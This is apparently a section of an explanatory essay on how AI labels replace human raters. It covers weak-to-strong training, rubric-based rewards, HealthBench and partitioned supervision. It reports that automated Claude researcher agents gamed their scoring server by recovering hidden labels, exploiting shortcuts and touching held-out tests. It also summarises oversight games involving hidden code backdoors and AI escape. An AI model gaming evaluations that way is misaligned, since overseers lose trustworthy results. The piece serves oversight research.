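The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 72% and the ceiling is 80%, then the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, and the PGR is 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

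PGR doesn't show which mistakes remain. A student could reach a PGR of 0.6 by avoiding its supervisor's careless errors while still approving every program with a double-booking flaw. PGR also can't be calculated for work that people can't judge, because both the ceiling and the accuracies require correct answers.

### The automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that AI models working as researchers had achieved a large improvement in performance gap recovered (PGR). *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a chat model with half a billion parameters as the weak supervisor and a newer one with four billion as the student. The student had to decide which of two chatbot responses was better, the same task an AI labeller performs.

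Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace, a suggested direction and a forum for sharing results. The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

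Several of the successful methods use the strong model's knowledge to estimate which weak labels are likely to be correct. One, which reached a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the data whose labels best fit the strong model's existing representations of the examples. Another, which reached 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example, corrects the labels accordingly, trains the student on them, and then repeats the process with the improved student.

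Weak-to-strong training is a sensible way to bring out an ability the strong model already has, but it is less reassuring as oversight because the student's own predictions end up determining which of the supervisor's labels it rejects. If the student has a false belief or a bad goal, it will treat correct labels that contradict it as the supervisor's mistakes.

The 0.97 is probably also too high an estimate of how well the method works. The agents could submit as often as they liked, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in effect turned the test data into data for choosing between methods. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept whichever model scored best and used it to train the next. They also worked out the correct labels for the five examples they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose or fell.

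On mathematics and coding, the agents found ways to do without the supervisor. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. Others ran the programs they were meant to assess, or worked out which model had written each program and how often that model was right. The researchers had tried to remove such shortcuts but had not predicted any of these. Some even worked on the harder problems that the researchers had set aside as a separate test.

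Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the public account of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating. It also describes a fairer test, in which the researchers applied the two best methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding. They could adjust settings but not change the methods.

| Method | Chat responses | Mathematics | Coding |
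|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing method, tuned by people | 0.23 | not stated | about half of 0.47 |
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second-best method | not stated | 0.75 | below 0 |

The best method kept most of its advantage in mathematics and some of it in coding, so at least part of that advantage was clearly real. The second-best method depended heavily on guesses the strong model made without training, which were much worse for code.

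The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. Accuracy on a dataset of helpful responses rose by half a point, which is within the margin of error. Anthropic says they tested the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, they tested the one that had scored 0.78. The untrained Sonnet model's own preferences between responses were too weak to use for correcting the labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences too crudely, by having the model choose "A" or "B" without reasoning first, so a better-designed trial might succeed.

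The study also shows, on a small scale, the problem it was meant to help with. The agents searched for anything that raised the score, so people had to read their methods to find out which results were genuine, and could do so because the methods were still understandable. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have, but they expect that to change if researchers reward agents only for results.

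### How fast oversight weakens

Every experiment so far used one or a few fixed gaps in ability between supervisor and supervised. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated what happens as the gap grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to catch it. They then fitted lines relating each side's skill at the game to its general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. On that scale, a model with a 400-point lead should win about ten out of eleven votes.

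They also allowed for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose a weak model has a 50% chance of successfully overseeing a strong one directly, but an 80% chance of overseeing a model halfway between, which has an 80% chance of overseeing the strong one. Both steps have to succeed, so the chain works 64% of the time. The figures below assume the best number of steps for each game.

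| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help find the killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malfunction that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model | 9.4% |

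Debate has the highest figure in the table, but at the gap shown there the judge barely did better than chance. Success falls further as the gap widens, except in debate, where it levels off near 50%, the level of chance.

These estimates warrant considerable caution because they extend the fitted lines past the data. The models in the experiment had Arena scores from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, not 400. In the backdoor games that the models actually played, even the strongest attackers won only about half the time against the weakest overseers.

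The backdoor result is also less alarming than it looks. More capable attackers did better mainly because they more often inserted a malfunction that worked while the program still passed its ordinary tests. The overseer was no less likely to spot these working malfunctions than those from less capable attackers. The malfunctions were simple and often obvious to people.

Debate appeared to show the opposite pattern, with results improving when the judges were better but not when the debaters were. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the more capable judges may have known more of the answers, since the questions stayed equally hard throughout. A test of oversight would need to make the questions harder as the judges improved.

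None of the games involved training, and the deceivers were following instructions to deceive. Engels and colleagues suggest trying their method next in more realistic settings, including RLHF. Until somebody does, the percentages are no guide to how often an AI labeller would fail. The study is more useful for showing that the outcome depends heavily on the task, so success in one game is little evidence of success in another.

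### Adding a critic to RLAIF

Of these results, the benefit of a single critique carries over most easily to RLAIF as developers practise it. Adding a critique requires one more model call before labelling, but no people or new training method. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost six cents. Even if the extra call tripled that, the label would cost about a quarter of their estimate for a human one.

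Elasky and colleagues' experiment differs from most RLAIF labelling because its judges decided whether one answer was correct, while an RLAIF labeller usually compares two. The answers were also programs and puzzle grids, which had a definite right answer. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could also find a hidden assumption in a research proposal, but they have not tested this. They advise developers to check first, on their own kind of task, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The first check requires some problems with known answers.

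Weak-to-strong training applies to RLAIF only when the labeller is weaker than the model it trains, which may happen if developers use older models as labellers. Given the lack of gains on Sonnet 4, developers can't yet count on the stronger model to correct a weaker labeller's mistakes.

Elasky and colleagues measured only the labels, so the critic also hasn't been tested on a policy trained on its verdicts. The critic and the author were the same model, and the critic's usual mistake was to approve a wrong answer. Training would reward those wrong answers, so a developer would have to keep retesting the critic on the policy's latest answers during training.

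## What do people still supply when AI does the labelling?

AI now does much of the judging of individual responses that people used to do. People still set the standards for a good response, although models have begun to draft these too. People also supply correct answers to hard questions and check the results.

Whether a model can take over a rater's job depends on what the rater is meant to contribute. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the public, which gives developers reason to follow the raters' choices even if the developers disagree with them.

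These roles help explain which work was easy to hand over to AI. The raters who compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues extended the researchers' judgement. An AI labeller can do the same if it follows instructions well, and the researchers can overrule it when they disagree. A doctor who assesses a diagnosis provides evidence, so a model can replace the doctor only where its assessments are about as reliable. The authority of a representative group is harder to hand over, because a model is not a member of the public. At most, it could predict what the group would choose.

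### How a rubric becomes a reward

With a rubric, a developer can apply one expert's judgement to any number of responses. The expert lists the criteria that a good answer should meet and gives each one a weight. An AI judge then marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the company Scale AI. One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table scores two invented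 answers on three of the rubric's criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer that recommends all 780 units | Answer that recommends 150 and explains why, without the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains why a partial dose is safer | 4 | not met | met |
| Reward | | 5/14 = 0.36 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

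The first answer's arithmetic is correct, and a rater with no medical training could easily prefer it. The judge doesn't need that training to see that 780 is not 150, because the rubric supplies the medical knowledge.

However, a rubric covers only what its author thought of. If an engineer's rubric for the clinic's appointment program omits simultaneous requests, the tidy version that double-books patients can get full marks. If the rubric includes them, the judge still has to work out whether the program handles them correctly, which may be as hard as finding the flaw without a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking in rubric-guided training as overfitting to a brittle rubric.

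Writing the criteria costs far more than having an AI judge apply them. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a small model on about 320 prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each. Over 50 training steps, the judge made about 95,000 criterion judgments across roughly 12,800 responses, for about $12. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the cost of having experts write criteria for medical questions "prohibitive".

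### HealthBench

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, illustrates how much expert work rubrics can take. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. An AI grader scores each response by the share of the maximum points it earns, so OpenAI can test a new model without asking a physician to read its answers.

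To check the grader, OpenAI also had physicians mark whether responses met certain criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these marks, made by 186 physicians. They report that the grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 on macro-F1, the measure used in the debate experiments, where a perfect score is 1. Physicians agreed with one another no better than with a model, with agreement ranging from 55% to 75% in both cases.

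Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly change that, because differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and most of the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant context, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Clearer prompts might help, though only slightly, since ambiguity and missing context accounted for about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

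GPT-4.1 was about as good as an additional physician at judging whether criteria were met. But the comparison covers only 34 shared criteria, and it tests whether the model applies them as a physician would, not whether the physicians left out an important one.

### Who has to write the rubric?

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether experts need to write the rubrics. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, giving the AI judge different material for each copy. They then scored the copies on 1,000 other prompts, using the physicians' rubrics.

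| What the AI judge had during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote unaided | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

In the three rubric conditions, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score out of ten, instead of marking each criterion for a weighted sum. The single score worked better in the study's main comparison, and Gunjal and colleagues say the weighted sum can be brittle.

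The physicians' rubrics did no better than the ones a model wrote from reference answers, even though physicians had also written the rubrics for the test. So the expert may only need to supply a good answer, which a model can turn into a rubric. Judges are also more accurate with a correct reference answer, as the finance experiment showed. Reference answers were much less useful as examples to imitate, since a model trained to copy expert answers scored only 20.4%.

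Gunjal and colleagues found that physicians' rubrics added 10.9 points to the plain judge's result, while rubrics written without expert help added 8.1. They conclude that expert guidance is crucial, but these figures support a weaker claim. They also say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed a reference answer alone, but their table shows a difference of 0.3 points. The models that wrote these rubrics date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help.

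Models may have more trouble listing mistakes to avoid. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria that warned against particular errors, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that anticipating a model's most serious failures often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. Someone who has run a booking system would think to list a failure like the clinic's double-booking flaw.

On some tasks, models already write criteria that work as well as human ones. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes a small model trained on 19,000 rubrics that another model wrote. Three DeepSeek models scored as well or slightly better when they revised their writing using the small model's criteria than when they used human-curated ones. The paper covers open-ended writing, though, where a missing criterion is less likely to hurt anyone than in medicine.

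In other projects, people still supply preference labels, but the labels train a model that writes the grading rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), people choose the better of two research reports, and the model learns to write rubrics under which the preferred report scores higher.

*Rubricon* (2026) uses model-written rubrics for training and expert-written rubrics for the final test. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, because a policy that has learned to exploit a bad training rubric should do worse on the experts' rubric. But the same Gemini model did the marking in both, so the test could miss marking mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to improve the marking by training the judge on the median mark from several leading models, though errors that most of them share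 would remain.

### Anthropic's constitution of 2026

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company says Claude uses the document to produce training data, including material that helps it learn the constitution, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings do the same job as the AI labels of 2022. Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement how many of Claude's training labels come from this process or how people check them.

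The standard behind the labels has changed a great deal since 2022, when the labeller applied one short principle at a time. The new constitution is more than 80 pages long and gives reasons for its guidance. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation, but it acknowledges that judgement offers less predictability, transparency and "evaluability". An auditor can check a label against a one-sentence principle much more easily than against a long document that requires the labeller to weigh many considerations. Anthropic kept fixed prohibitions for a few very dangerous requests, such as help with a bioweapons attack.

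Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the document, and Anthropic thanks sixteen outside commenters by name. Several Claude models gave feedback on drafts and wrote the first drafts of many passages. AI therefore contributed to the standard as well as the labels, but Anthropic's staff decided what to keep.

In Coyne's terms, labels based on this constitution extend Anthropic's judgement. The outside commenters could advise the company but had no authority over the text. In 2023 Anthropic said it was exploring more democratic ways to produce a constitution, which could give the public some of that authority.

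Anthropic also expects people to keep checking the trained model. In the constitution, it asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to find and correct its flaws, because imperfect training could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views. In the announcement, Anthropic warns that training methods that work now might fail on more capable models, so it says it is also working on evaluations, investigations of alignment failures, and tools for understanding models' internal workings. The announcement does not repeat the 2023 description of Constitutional AI as a successful example of scalable oversight.

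### What demand for experts can show

According to Elasky and colleagues, methods for fixing weak AI labels often bring human experts back to design rubrics and curate data. One example they cite is work by Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. If developers keep paying for this work, that suggests AI labels have not replaced expert judgement. But the amount they spend on experts is weak evidence, because it could stay high for other reasons.

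Some of the money pays for evaluation. HealthBench and EuroExec, the set of business questions that professionals wrote and graded, are both tests. A developer could train entirely on AI labels and still hire physicians to check whether the model gives safe advice.

Developers also want models to do harder work than in 2022, when raters mostly judged short summaries and chat replies. Even if AI took over every labelling task from that year, spending on experts could still rise because developers have moved on to medicine, law and finance.

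Cheap AI labels can increase the demand for experts. When an AI judge can apply a rubric to thousands of responses for a few dollars, each rubric becomes more useful, so a developer may buy more of them from experts. A fall in spending on crowdworkers would not prove that AI labels are as good as theirs, since a developer might accept slightly worse labels at a hundredth of the price.

Gunjal and colleagues ran a better test by training the same model with and without the experts' contribution. The model scored 2.8 points higher when trained with the physicians' rubrics than with rubrics an AI wrote unaided.

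### Ruling out wrong answers

Rubrics and reference answers require someone who knows what a good answer contains. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes a method for questions that no single expert can answer. Each question has several possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The developer picks one of these specialists at random and asks only whether the correct answer lies in their field. For example, a cardiologist might not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart disease.

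If the specialist says yes, the developer has the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the developer has ruled out one wrong answer. Let q be the share of these rejections in which the model had chosen some other option. Then:

estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose each question has four options and the model is right 70% of the time. When it is right, it never picks the option the specialist rejected. In the other 30% of cases it picks one of the three wrong options, and a third of those picks are the rejected one. It therefore picks the rejected option in 10% of cases and avoids it in 90%, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The developer can estimate the model's accuracy this way without knowing the correct answer to any of the questions.

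A rejection carries less information than a correct answer, so the developer needs more of them. In this example, it takes about 386 rejections to match the precision of 100 correct answers. With sixteen options and a model that is right a fifth of the time, it would take 7,100 rejections. The formula also magnifies specialists' mistakes. If those mistakes shift q by two percentage points, the estimate moves by six points with four options and by 30 with sixteen.

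The researchers tested the method with specialist rejections simulated from known answers. On questions from a medical licensing exam, 300 rejections gave an average estimate of 92.67%, compared with 92.66% from all the correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, the average estimate was 77%, compared with 78%, but the estimates from the three runs had a standard deviation of more than 12 points. The researchers then used rejections to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining calls to a model. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

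Real specialists may be biased or unsure, and their fields may overlap. The method also needs a list of possible answers that includes the right one. The paper suggests that it could work for debugging, with each engineer confirming that a bug does not come from their own component. But in the clinic's program, the double bookings come from how the booking form and the database interact. The engineers responsible for these two components might each find nothing wrong with their own code, and so rule out both.
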